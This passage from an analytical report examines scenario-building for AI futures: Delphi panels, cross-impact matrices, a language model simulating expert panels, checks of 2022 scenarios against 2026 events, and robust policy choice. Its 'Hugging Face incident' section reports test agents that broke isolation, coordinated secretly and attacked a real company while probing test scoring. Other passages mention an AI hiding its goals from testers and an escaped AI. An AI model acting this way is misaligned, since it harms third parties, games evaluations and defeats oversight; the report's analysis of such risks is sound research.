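The choice of experts affects the results. Kilian's survey drew heavily on Western respondents who already followed AI safety, and a larger sample of the same kind would have reduced the margin of error but kept the same assumptions. A study of international rivalry needs people who know how the Chinese government makes decisions and people who know how its rivals think it does. Adding them may increase disagreement, which is useful information if the original agreement came from how the experts were selected.

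In a group meeting, a senior or confident member can decide a score that others privately doubt. Ross and Ross note that workshops seldom document dissent, so a later reader who sees a +2 can't tell whether everyone accepted it. The Delphi method is meant to prevent this kind of influence by having experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again, usually for two to four rounds.

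The evidence for Delphi is fairly good over short periods. Koessler and Schuett report that it usually does better than unstructured discussion or a simple average of individual answers on near-term forecasts and questions with known numerical answers. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, in which a panel predicted whether 18 scenarios for the American mental health profession would happen over 30 years and was right about 14. Coin tosses would do that well only about 1.5% of the time, but predicting how a profession will develop is probably easier than predicting the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

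Delphi can also create false agreement if people move towards the middle because they are tired of defending an unusual answer. Keeping the first-round scores and the reasons for dissent lets analysts see whether people were persuaded by an argument or just gave way.

Tiredness is a serious problem. A CIB matrix with fifteen factors of three states each needs 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. If a group discusses each one for two minutes, that takes 63 hours. Long before the end, people will start to repeat the previous answer or enter a zero just to move on, and analysts can't distinguish those zeros from real judgements of no influence. Dropping five factors cuts the number of scores to 810. Analysts can also repeat some early questions near the end to see whether the answers have drifted.

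Confidence codes like those in the German energy model help with both hasty and uninformed judgements. But they depend on experts knowing when they are likely to be wrong, which overconfident people fail to do.

Vivid stories cause a different error. Psychologists have found that people sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, which it can't be. In a cross-impact study, an expert might imagine that rivalry leads to secrecy, secrecy to a reckless launch and the launch to disaster. If the expert then also scores rivalry as a direct cause of disaster, the same influence is counted twice. This is easier to catch if the expert has to explain the mechanism behind the score and give the best reason why the influence might run the other way.

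### When the average belongs to nobody

Averaging the experts' scores can remove a disagreement that should decide the result. In the small CIB model of rivalry, pace and diffusion, if half the experts think that rivalry concentrates AI (+2) and the other half think that it spreads AI (−2), the average is 0.

With each camp's own scores, and with the average, the consistent scenarios are:

| Rivalry's effect on concentration | Scenario with cooperation | Scenario with rivalry |
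|---|---|---|
| First camp: +2 | slow progress, widely held AI | fast progress, concentrated AI |
| Second camp: −2 | slow progress, widely held AI | fast progress, widely held AI |
| Average: 0 | slow progress, widely held AI | fast progress, concentrated AI |

Averaging the experts' judgements produces the first camp's result, because fast progress also favours concentration in this model and rivalry no longer counts against it. This excludes the second camp's future, an arms race in which almost anyone can hold powerful AI, even though half the experts expected it. Using a separate matrix for each camp keeps both futures, as well as the one the camps share.

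Disagreement on this scale is normal in forecasts about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. A study that reports only the median therefore leaves out much of the panel's uncertainty.

### What 272 experts agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the largest recent exercise of this kind, a Delphi study that surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025. Most had worked on AI risk for at least two years. In the later rounds, they could change their answers after seeing charts of everyone's ratings, anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of the comments. The study had three rounds, and 214 of the experts completed them all.

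Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. This is better than a single rating because an expert can say that a risk will probably be minor but might be disastrous.

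The five risks with the highest average severity, if companies and governments carry on as they are, were:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
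| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The averages in this group differ by at most 0.05, so their order isn't meaningful. The intervals show how much the panel's average might have changed with a different draw of similar experts, but not how far the panel as a whole might be from the truth.

The percentages also don't all refer to the same kind of event. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or a lasting authoritarian takeover, so two experts could agree on 20% while imagining very different disasters. The researchers acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across types of harm, and that the numbers summarise beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. They add that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk and rate the risks they specialise in may be more worried than most. Of the experts who gave a region, 79% were from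 Europe or North America.

The experts agreed less about which risks mattered most. Each could choose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, and only 26.8% chose weapons and cyber-attacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

In the study, experts agreed more at the extremes when they rated how vulnerable different groups were. Consensus required at least 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median and a majority to be exactly on it (over 60% according to the main text, over 50% according to the supplement). Experts reached it in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". This gap is partly arithmetic, because the median can be the top rating only if about half the experts choose it, whereas a median in the middle of the scale can come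 from two camps on either side.

In judging severity, the experts disagreed most sharply about the chance of catastrophe. Some thought misaligned AI was unlikely but would rapidly be catastrophic if it occurred, while others thought current designs made it implausible. Their average estimate was about 17%, but a panel split evenly between 2% and 32% would produce the same figure. A government would much rather know which argument was right than know the average.

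For cross-impact analysis, the main gap is that nobody asked how the risks affect one another. The researchers warn against combining the percentages, and the result would depend on how the risks are linked. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63% if the five risks in the table were independent, 21.5% if they overlapped as much as possible, and 89.9% if no two could happen together. Some of the risks also overlap by definition. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

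### One language model as five experts

In a paper that has not been peer reviewed, Ross and Ross filled the 1,890 cells of their matrix for Germany's energy transition without consulting human experts. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to simulate a panel of five experts, one each for policy, technology, infrastructure and markets, society, and European affairs. The model chose the factors and defined their states, then filled in the matrix in batches small enough for it to process.

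The simulated experts were instructed to argue and not to agree too quickly. Each had to give a position and reasons, and the transcript recorded any dissent before the panel settled on a score and a confidence code. The same model then played ten stakeholders, including industry, unions, households and environmental groups, who chose one pathway from four finalists. Finally, it played three modellers who turned that pathway into figures for emissions, carbon prices and other quantities.

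In the simulations, a growing share of pathways was on course for net zero by 2050. In the pathway the stakeholder panel chose, hydrogen stays limited throughout and climate policy becomes strict only in 2045. The panel was told to prefer pathways that reach net zero, so its choice of one is not a result of the analysis. The 2045 policy change came from a random transition that the model allowed, not from the cross-impact scores.

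Ross and Ross say that the approach can produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months, at almost no extra cost per run. A small organisation could afford a full matrix, and a large one could repeat the exercise with different panels to see which conclusions hold. The record is also far more complete than the minutes of most workshops. Anyone who doubts a score can look up the argument for it in the transcripts, although they exceed 250,000 words and would take more than sixteen hours to read in full.

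A recorded argument can still be wrong, and Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel. The closest comparison is Homer-Dixon's finding that Claude matched 40% of his team's scores in the Polycrisis Core Model. The more often both used zero, the more of this agreement could be due to chance. If each had put zeros in 60% of the cells at random, they would have agreed on about 36% of all cells from the zeros alone.

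Language models have become better at forecasting, but for them too this is a separate skill from judging how strongly one factor affects another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* presents ForecastBench, which scores models' forecasts of real-world events. On its version of the Brier score, where lower is better, the institute reported 0.131 for GPT-4 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, released nearly two years later. Newer models have long since replaced both. These scores show that models can learn to predict events whose outcomes become known, but not whether they can judge how strongly public opinion affects the pace of building power lines.

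The deeper difficulty is that five simulated experts are one model. A panel improves on an individual because its members make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If *n* experts are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation *ρ*, the variance of their average error, as a share of one expert's, is:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

Averaging the judgements of five experts with unrelated errors leaves 0.2 of the error variance, so the typical error falls by more than half. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, 0.84 of the variance remains and the typical error falls by only 8%. Even a hundred such experts would reduce it by only about 10%. Nobody has measured the correlation for simulated panels, but the five roles share the same training, so a false belief about hydrogen costs is likely to affect the judgements of both the technology specialist and the policy specialist.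 Human experts who have read the same books share errors too, though probably fewer.

Testing the matrix with random variations doesn't solve this. Ross and Ross vary each score separately, so the errors tend to cancel when the program adds them up. Each sum contains 14 scores. If each score has an independent error of typically half a point, the sum will typically be off by about 1.9 points. But if the model overrates every influence in favour of net zero by half a point, the sum will be off by 7, which could easily change the result. The confidence codes won't reveal this bias either, because the same model supplied them.

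Ross and Ross suggest that different models could play the different experts. This should help, although the models learn from much of the same text. Human specialists could also check the model's scores. They wouldn't need to review all 1,890, because analysts can identify the few whose revision would change the consistent scenarios. Analysts should ask for the specialists' own scores before showing them the model's, since people who see a plausible number first tend to stay close to it.

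## Can the scenarios be checked against events?

Events are a more independent check than human specialists, who can correct a language model's scores but may also be wrong. By October 2026, almost four years had passed since Kilian and colleagues posted their study online. That is long enough to test some of its assumptions about AI, although its four futures extend to 2042 and beyond.

### What can count against a set of scenarios

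A list of possible futures makes no claim about which one will happen, so no single history can refute it. If the world ends up like Emergence, the other three futures may still have been possible. But history can show that the set was badly built:

- A factor was missing, and something outside the model turned out to shape events.
- A state that the experts judged unlikely occurred. One such surprise means little, but many suggest that the ratings were poor.
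- Two states that the analysts had treated as incompatible occurred together. One case is enough, because they had claimed it couldn't happen.

An exclusion in a morphological analysis is the easiest claim to refute. The Centre for Future Generations excluded any state-led race before AI can speed up its own research, and a single such race would refute that exclusion. The Kilian study seems to have excluded almost no pairs, so events could hardly refute it in this way.

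There is also little chance of a surprise from an unlikely state, because respondents gave only 8 of the 46 states a likelihood below 0.40. The four futures together include every state of takeoff, diffusion and arrival date, so any outcome for one of these factors will appear in at least one future.

Events can count against CIB more easily, because it implies that the world will tend to leave inconsistent scenarios. In the invented matrix of rivalry, pace and diffusion, the combination of rivalry, fast progress and widely held AI was inconsistent because rivalry was assumed to concentrate AI. If that combination lasted for twenty years, the score for rivalry's effect on diffusion would look wrong. But CIB sets no time limit, so a defender could always reply that the change is still coming. Analysts can rule out this reply by setting a deadline in advance.

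If models assign probabilities to scenarios, a single history can at least provide evidence for one model over another. Suppose one matrix gave a 2% chance to the combination that occurred, and a rival matrix gave it 0.2%. The combination was unlikely under both but ten times more likely under the first, so anyone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the first by 10 to 1.

### Are scenarios scientific?

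In 2025, the journal *Futures*, which had published the Kilian study, carried a critical article by R. A. Rosen called *Problems with creating useful scientifically valid futures scenarios*. Ross cites it to support a fairly narrow point, that a single central path or band of outcomes often isn't enough to guide policy. The title also raises the broader issue of scientific validity. A scenario that predicts nothing can't turn out wrong, so it is hard to call it scientific.

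Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, is also unsure whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories, and complains that people who build them neglect forecasting.

Ross describes CIB over time as "structured expert judgement stepped through time" and warns against treating its pathways like those of an economic model that researchers have tested against data. He also thinks some CIB researchers have used the method to assess policies when the experts' scores couldn't support that.

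Two articles that *Futures* published in March 2026 suggest a defence of scenarios, although neither cites Rosen. Virmajoki argues in *The shining* that a method has to be justified by its goal, so a method meant to make people reflect doesn't fail just because it gives no precise forecast. This is a fair answer to anyone who judges every scenario as a prediction, but somebody then has to show that the scenarios achieve their goal. Virmajoki accepts this, and asks whether narratives based on interviews are robust enough for the people who will use them.

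According to a European Environment Agency review, the limited research on the impact of scenarios suggests that they can improve decisions and help individuals learn, though less so if the method is flawed. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) offers criteria for judging a scenario's quality, which reviewers can apply without waiting to see what happens.

Neither kind of check can replace a comparison with events when a study makes causal claims. A workshop might help officials think more clearly about AI and still leave them with the wrong idea of how rivalry affects it. If they then base a treaty on that idea, the quality of the discussion won't correct the mistake.

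The other article, *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* by Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues, is an editorial guide concerned mainly with mathematical models. It points out that a model can change the future it describes. During the coronavirus pandemic, governments used scenarios of rapid spread to justify strict quarantines, which then stopped the scenarios from coming true. The same could happen with AI if governments read about Emergence and agree to avoid an arms race. It would be a success if Emergence then did not occur.

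But scenario writers could use this argument to excuse any mistake, so it is convincing only if there is evidence that decision-makers acted because of the warning. Derbyshire and colleagues also ask authors to put relevance before precision, which is reasonable for a study of the 2040s. Readers still have to be able to recognise a scenario when it happens, and some of the 2022 definitions are too imprecise for that.

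### Pace, paradigm and timeline

The clearest evidence concerns capability. Respondents gave a likelihood of only 0.27 to AI staying about as capable as it was in 2022. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, more than 270 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, most of which involve software. Even so, AI is clearly more capable than it was in 2022, and respondents were right to consider stagnation unlikely.

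The type of takeoff is still uncertain, since several years of quick progress neither confirm nor rule out a later jump that takes only days. So far, events most closely match the moderate competitive takeoff, because companies and governments expect rapid change and are pursuing it.

The paradigm is harder to check because the survey's definitions allow the same development to support all three states. Respondents favoured a hybrid of current machine learning and something else (0.72) over an entirely new approach (0.60) or the current one (0.50). Developers have since used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make language models reason at length before they answer. This could count as the current paradigm, because the models are still large neural networks, or as a hybrid, which the survey defined as current methods plus additional learning techniques. It could also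 count as a new approach, because the survey's definition of one gives "system two reasoning", meaning slow and deliberate thought, as an example.

For the timeline, current forecasts can only be compared with the 2022 ratings if the definitions are kept in view:

| Source | What has to arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Kilian and colleagues, 2022 | AI that can complete most human cognitive tasks | under 20 years: 0.42; 20–40 years: 0.66; over 40 years: 0.43 |
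| Metaculus, July 2026 | one system that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on exam and programming questions | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The institute's dates assume that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

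The Metaculus date falls in the study's earliest period and the other two in the middle one. Different definitions explain part of the gap. Outperforming nearly all professionals in every such occupation is much harder than completing most cognitive tasks, so an expert could expect the first in 2050 and the second well before 2042. The Metaculus test is easier in some ways, but it requires a robot.

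If high-level machine intelligence arrives in the 2030s, it will have arrived in the period with the lowest rating. That would count only slightly against the ratings, because a rating of 0.42 does not mean that arrival in that period was considered unlikely.

### Who has the technology, and where

Respondents considered multipolar diffusion the most likely, followed by decentralised. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That places the world between two of the study's states, because a handful of companies hold the best systems but almost anyone with enough computing power can soon obtain something similar.

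A four-month lag matters more when progress is faster. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the lag equals about one doubling. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would equal four doublings, and the best closed system could handle tasks sixteen times as long. Diffusion could therefore take the same number of months while power became much more concentrated.

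The leading developers are private American companies, which matches the developer type and region that respondents rated most likely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in late September 2026, with a score of 58, on an index published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. The strongest open models came from China. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its model, just ahead of two other Chinese ones.

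The survey asked where the first high-level machine intelligence would appear, so this doesn't yet answer its question. But giving each future only one state can't represent a world in which American companies lead and Chinese companies supply the best models that anyone can download.

### Rivalry and governance

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced that it would set up a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Within days, according to the Associated Press, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

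The two developments look contradictory because the study treats rivalry and cooperation as alternatives, but rivals also need ways to prevent accidents. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and continued their arms race for another quarter of a century. The study defines cooperation as countries treating AI as a global public good, and an incident channel falls far short of that. The evidence doesn't fully meet the study's definition of an arms race either, which requires governments to take control of research.

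Some evidence also fits monopolisation, in which technology companies buy smaller ones to control AI resources. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had confirmed its purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion.

International governance remains weak, with no inspections and no binding limits on advanced AI. Respondents were almost evenly divided between weak (0.44), moderate (0.49) and strong governance (0.43), so nearly any outcome would have fitted their answers.

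Corporate safety standards have both loosened and tightened. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In September, it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The heads of six technology companies then signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and external audits.

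The study's unusual combination of fierce competition and improving safety standards therefore has a partial real-world counterpart. It is unclear whether the new promises will hold under that competition.

Domestic law is the most obvious missing factor. The study has factors for international governance and for companies' own standards, but none for what a single government requires. A country that passed strict laws and one that repealed them could therefore look the same in the 2022 model. Much of the actual regulation is domestic or comes from the European Union. New York's law on frontier AI takes effect in January 2027, and in July 2026 the EU postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later.

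### The Hugging Face incident

Respondents rated failures as the most likely main risk (0.74), ahead of misuse (0.62) and structural harm (0.61). The most detailed evidence comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

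No person intended the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't fit the study's definition of misuse. It looks most like Shadow Intelligent Networks, because the agents organised themselves. But the agents in that scenario are widely distributed and each has modest capabilities, whereas these all belonged to one leading company, which was able to contain them. The agents' focus on the scoring also resembles the unintended goals in Emergence. The study gave these two scenarios very different impact ratings, and the incident doesn't show which rating is more accurate.

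One incident can't establish which risk is dominant. Investigators had unusually good records of what the agents did, but a slow loss of human judgement would leave no comparable records.

The aftermath provides rare evidence that one factor influenced another. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Because the company explained why it slowed down, analysts don't have to infer the influence from timing alone. They can record that a serious failure hindered progress, at least at one company. The effect was small, since two weeks is about an eighth of the estimated doubling time.

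### One future or several?

The table compares the highest-rated states with the evidence up to early October 2026:

| Factor | Rated most likely in 2022 | Evidence by October 2026 | Closest future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI ecology (0.66) | large gains since 2022 | any except Balancing Act |
| Takeoff | two moderate types (0.55 each) | rapid, expected and competitive so far | Accelerating Change |
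| Paradigm | hybrid (0.72) | fits all three definitions | can't tell |
| Arrival | 20–40 years (0.66) | forecasts from 2032 to 2050 | Emergence, or one of the two middle futures |
| Diffusion | multipolar (0.66) | several leaders, with open models about four months behind | Accelerating Change |
| Developer and region | institution (0.70), US or Western Europe (0.78) | American companies lead | Accelerating Change or Shadow Intelligent Networks |
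| Race dynamics | arms race (0.67) | rivalry, company takeovers and a first US–China dialogue | Emergence and Accelerating Change |
| International governance | moderate (0.49) | weak | none clearly |
| Corporate standards | moderate improvement (0.54) | one pledge dropped, new outside checks promised | Accelerating Change, in part |
| Main class of risk | failures (0.74) | agents attacked a real company during a test | Shadow Intelligent Networks and Emergence |

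The world of 2026 has features of several scenarios. Accelerating Change matches it best overall and Balancing Act worst, but the rivalry and some of the forecasts fit Emergence, and the Hugging Face attack most resembles Shadow Intelligent Networks.

Four complete futures would cover only four of the model's 15 million combinations, so events were almost certain to match a mixture of scenarios rather than any single one. A mixture is therefore weak evidence against the study.

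Events have matched the two communities of states in the respondents' ratings less well. One community linked Asia with private or academic developers, an arms race and an early arrival, while the other linked the West with multipolar diffusion, cooperation and a late arrival. In 2026, private companies in the US lead a competitive field with several strong players, and many forecasters expect an early arrival, which mixes states from both communities. A forecast based on these communities would have paired an American lead with far more cooperation than there has been.

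### Grading a dated storyline

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's storyline from April 2025, can be proved wrong much sooner because it attaches dates and numbers to events. The project has already graded the storyline's predictions for 2025 and found that, on its measures, events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A note from July 2026 gives a figure of about 75%.

An event that the story places 24 months after publication would take about 37 months at 65% of the story's pace, or 32 months at 75%. These corrections are useful, but they assume that the ratio stays constant. The story speeds up as AI takes over more AI research, so grading its first months mainly tests its extrapolation of existing trends.

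A grade is also more informative when compared with a rival forecast's. Suppose another forecaster had expected progress at half the pace of *AI 2027*. If actual progress ran at 65% of the *AI 2027* pace, it was 1.3 times as fast as the rival's forecast, while *AI 2027* was 1.5 times as fast as actual progress, so the rival came closer. At 75%, *AI 2027* came closer. The difference between the two published grades is therefore large enough to change which forecaster looks better.

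An average can also hide which measures fell behind. A grade of 75% could mean that every measure was slightly behind schedule, or that programming ability was on schedule and something else progressed at half the predicted speed. The difference matters to a reader who wants to know when AI will be able to automate research.

The grade doesn't test the story's claims about cause and effect. *AI 2027* could be right about the pace of progress in 2025 and wrong about how governments respond to it, or it could be too fast by a third and still be right that a race leads companies to ignore warning signs. To check a claim like the last one, researchers would have to look at what companies knew when they released a system and whether fear of a rival changed their decision.

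## What can governments and developers do with several futures at once?

Governments and AI companies must make many decisions long before anyone can tell which scenario was most accurate. With several scenarios, they can test a policy in each one, look for the factor that would change the outcome most, and choose early signs to watch for.

### Policies for one future or for all of them

Suppose a government can afford one of three policies. It could subsidise a national AI champion, pay for open models that anyone can use, or set up an independent team to test AI systems and respond to incidents. Officials score each policy from 0 to 10 in four futures, and consider anything below 5 unacceptable. With invented scores, the result might be:

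| Policy | Slow progress | Dominant companies | Arms race | Cooperation | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National champion | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6.0 |
| Open models | 9 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Testing team | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The testing team is the only policy that is acceptable in all of these futures, though it isn't the best in any of them. Planners call such a policy robust. It also has the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in the same future. The testing team is never more than 5 points behind the best policy, while the champion can fall 7 behind and open models 9.

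A robust policy may not be the best one in every future. If the arms race comes, a government with only a testing team would have done better to back the champion. The result also depends on which futures officials include. In a fifth future, where an AI system hides its goals from the people testing it, the testing team might score 1 and no longer be robust. A government that used only the four futures in the Kilian study would not test any policy against a future where countries cooperate.

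CFG's *AI Preparedness* applies this kind of test to European policy. Seven staff members scored more than forty measures for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and judged how each would perform in CFG's five futures. They kept twenty and rated six of them very urgent:

- create a single EU capital market
- hire AI specialists into government at close to industry pay
- speed up permits for data centres
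- use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyber-attacks
- fund research on making models harder to misuse
- fund basic research on AI safety.

A measure can be useful in several futures for different reasons. In Arms Race, public money funds safety research that competing companies neglect. In Take-off, researchers need the results before AI's abilities jump. Even in Plateau, methods that stop people removing a model's safeguards would help, because capable models are widely available. By contrast, CFG thinks making European industry an essential partner for AI companies would matter most in Big AI and less in Take-off, where automation might bypass traditional industries.

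CFG used the same five futures to find measures and to test them, so the test is weaker than it looks. CFG also gave priority to robust measures over ones that suit a single future. A plan for shutting down an escaped AI system might be useless in four futures but vital in the fifth, and a search for robust measures tends to discard it. A measure that helps in every future may still be a poor use of money if another would help more.

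CFG warns governments not to pick and choose from the list because the measures depend on one another, but concedes that its scoring doesn't capture those dependencies. A cross-impact matrix with policies as factors could capture them. The order of priority is also rough, since CFG's conclusion replaces two of the very urgent measures, hiring specialists and making models harder to misuse, with simpler digital regulation and a stronger position in semiconductors.

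### How the British government uses its scenarios

The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its five scenarios so that officials could add policies and see what happens. It recommends three exercises. One is backcasting, in which officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Another is stress testing, in which they run a policy through all five scenarios to find where it fails and which changes would help in more than one.

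In the third exercise, officials ask how shocks would affect their plans. A policy they rely on might fail, for example because nobody can test a general AI system in every possible use. A trend might stop, such as the narrowing gap between leading companies, or something unexpected might happen, such as worldwide support for safety standards. Welcome events can also upset a plan, since a department prepared only for rivalry may have nothing to offer when an agreement becomes possible.

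The office says departments have used its earlier scenarios widely. Its one detailed example comes from the Department of Health and Social Care, which treated highly capable AI as a given and asked how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, researchers and people from the AI industry, and revised the scenarios in response.

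Concentrating on capable AI made the exercise more relevant to the department's questions but left out Open Frontier, a scenario in which cyber-attacks generally outpace defences. Hospitals need to prepare for that future as much as for one with more capable AI. The case study explains how the department adapted the scenarios but doesn't name a policy that changed as a result, so it shows that the department used them, but not yet that it benefited from doing so.

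Canada's government has taken part in a similar exercise. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the work behind *AI National Security Scenarios* from CIGI, a Canadian think tank on international governance.

### Finding the factor to act on

Stress testing takes each future as given, but a cross-impact model can also help officials look for a way out of a bad one. In the small CIB matrix of rivalry, pace and diffusion, one stable scenario is an arms race in which rivals make fast progress and AI is concentrated. Officials could use the matrix to test whether a treaty that imposes cooperation would end that arms race.

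If the treaty collapses immediately, all three factors can change in the next round of updating. Fast progress and concentration both promote rivalry, so rivalry returns, while the brief cooperation slows progress. One round later, rivalry speeds progress up again, which restores the arms race.

If the treaty holds for one round, progress slows while governments are still cooperating. When the treaty ends, slow progress favours cooperation as much as concentration favours rivalry. A tied factor keeps its current state, so cooperation continues. AI then spreads more widely, which strengthens cooperation, and the model stays in this state without the treaty.

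The same method can compare other interventions:

| Imposed on the arms race | How long | Where the model settles after release |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | released at once | rivalry, fast, concentrated |
| Cooperation | one round | cooperation, slow, wide |
| Slow progress | any number of rounds | rivalry, fast, concentrated |
| Wide diffusion | any number of rounds | rivalry, fast, concentrated |
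| Slow progress and wide diffusion | one round | cooperation, slow, wide |

In this model, a pause in AI progress does not end the rivalry between governments on its own, however long it lasts. Slow progress pushes governments away from rivalry, but concentrated AI pushes them toward it just as strongly, so the rivalry continues and they speed up again when the pause ends. Spreading the technology also fails on its own, because fast progress keeps the rivalry going. The two measures end the rivalry only when combined, so an analyst who tested one factor at a time would have missed this solution.

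These results come from invented scores and are not advice on treaties. If concentration promoted rivalry by one point more, a treaty would have to hold for two rounds instead of one. If concentration had no effect on rivalry, a one-round pause would be enough. A round doesn't represent a year or any other fixed period, so the model can't show how long a real agreement would have to last.

The outcome also depends on the updating rule. Ross's rule changes only the factor furthest from its best-supported state, and just after the treaty collapses, race and pace are equally far from theirs. If pace changes first, even this failed treaty ends the arms race. Analysts should therefore look for interventions that work under several plausible rules and scores.

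Entering the arms race is also easier than leaving it. If rivalry breaks out in the cooperative scenario, the model ends in the arms race even if the analyst stops imposing the rivalry at once. Cooperation returns for one round along the way, so an official who checked during that round would think the danger had passed.

*Beyond Consistent Scenarios* (2026) introduces a measure of this kind of asymmetry, a "perturbation budget" that can differ between moving from one scenario to another and moving back. Counting the factors that differ between the two scenarios gives the same number in both directions. The paper calculates the budget without rounds of updating, on the grounds that repeated updating treats experts' rough scores as if they were measured rates at which effects spread. That objection also applies to the treaty example.

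### Choosing early signs

If a policy is right in one future and wrong in another, a government may be able to wait for evidence before committing to it. The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask what they should monitor to tell which future is approaching. A useful sign is much more likely in one future than in the others and appears while there is still time to act.

The invented policy table shows how strong a sign of an arms race has to be to change which policy is better. If officials have ruled out open models, which would do worst in an arms race, they have to choose between the champion and the testing team. Let *p* be the chance of an arms race, with the rest divided equally between the other three futures. The champion has an expected score of 10*p* + 4.67(1 − *p*), and the testing team 5*p* + 5.67(1 − *p*). The champion scores higher if *p* is above one in six, or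 about 17%.

Suppose officials put the chance of an arms race at 10%. They believe governments would take control of leading AI companies by a certain date in 80% of futures with an arms race, but in only 20% of the others. If governments do so, the chance of an arms race rises to 31%, and the champion becomes the better choice. If they haven't by that date, the chance falls to about 3%.

Higher spending on data centres would be a much weaker sign. If it occurred in 90% of arms races and 80% of other futures, seeing it would raise the chance of an arms race only from 10% to 11%. Officials could monitor such spending very accurately and still learn almost nothing about which policy to choose.

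Officials could track the delay between the best closed models and comparable open ones, which Epoch AI estimated at about four months in May 2026. In Transformation Economy the delay is about 18 months, while in Open Frontier open models nearly catch up. A growing delay would therefore count against Open Frontier. But it wouldn't distinguish Transformation Economy from Take-Off, where leading developers stop releasing open models, so officials would need a second sign. CFG tracks the availability of computing power and competition between organisations across all its scenarios.

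Some futures may give no usable warning. In the British Take-Off scenario, the leading system hides its goals, incidents look isolated and repairs seem to work. CFG argues that Europe couldn't build its capacity to respond quickly enough once Take-off had begun. For dangers like these, governments have to act before warning signs appear. For other dangers, they should write down in advance which sign would trigger which decision, because people can easily explain away an unwelcome sign.

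### Advice to AI companies

Koessler and Schuett recommend that AI companies use cross-impact analysis for a more immediate purpose, to judge how competitors would respond to a decision such as releasing a new model. A company would first list events that could affect competition over the next few years, including releases by rivals, new funding rounds and the founding of new AI companies. Experts would estimate initial and conditional probabilities for these events, and software would check the estimates for consistency and use them to produce scenarios and a map of the strongest connections between events.

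Finally, the company would change its own decision in the model and see how the probabilities of the other events changed. It should have the program settle that decision first, since settling everything in random order would understate the decision's effect, as it did in Gordon's chemical industry example.

The main benefit is that one exercise produces conditional forecasts, scenarios and a way to test decisions. Experts can also take part remotely and anonymously. But the technique is complicated and slow, and Koessler and Schuett found no studies of its accuracy. They also warn that the simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and can leave out extreme outcomes. This is a serious weakness for a company trying to prevent catastrophes.

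These drawbacks help explain why they only "encourage" the technique while strongly recommending Delphi studies and risk matrices. A Delphi study can also take months, but there is evidence that it works for near-term forecasts. A risk matrix ranks dangers by likelihood and consequence, so a company can decide which to deal with first. Neither replaces cross-impact analysis, because a standard risk matrix treats each danger separately and a Delphi study covers interactions only if someone asks about them.

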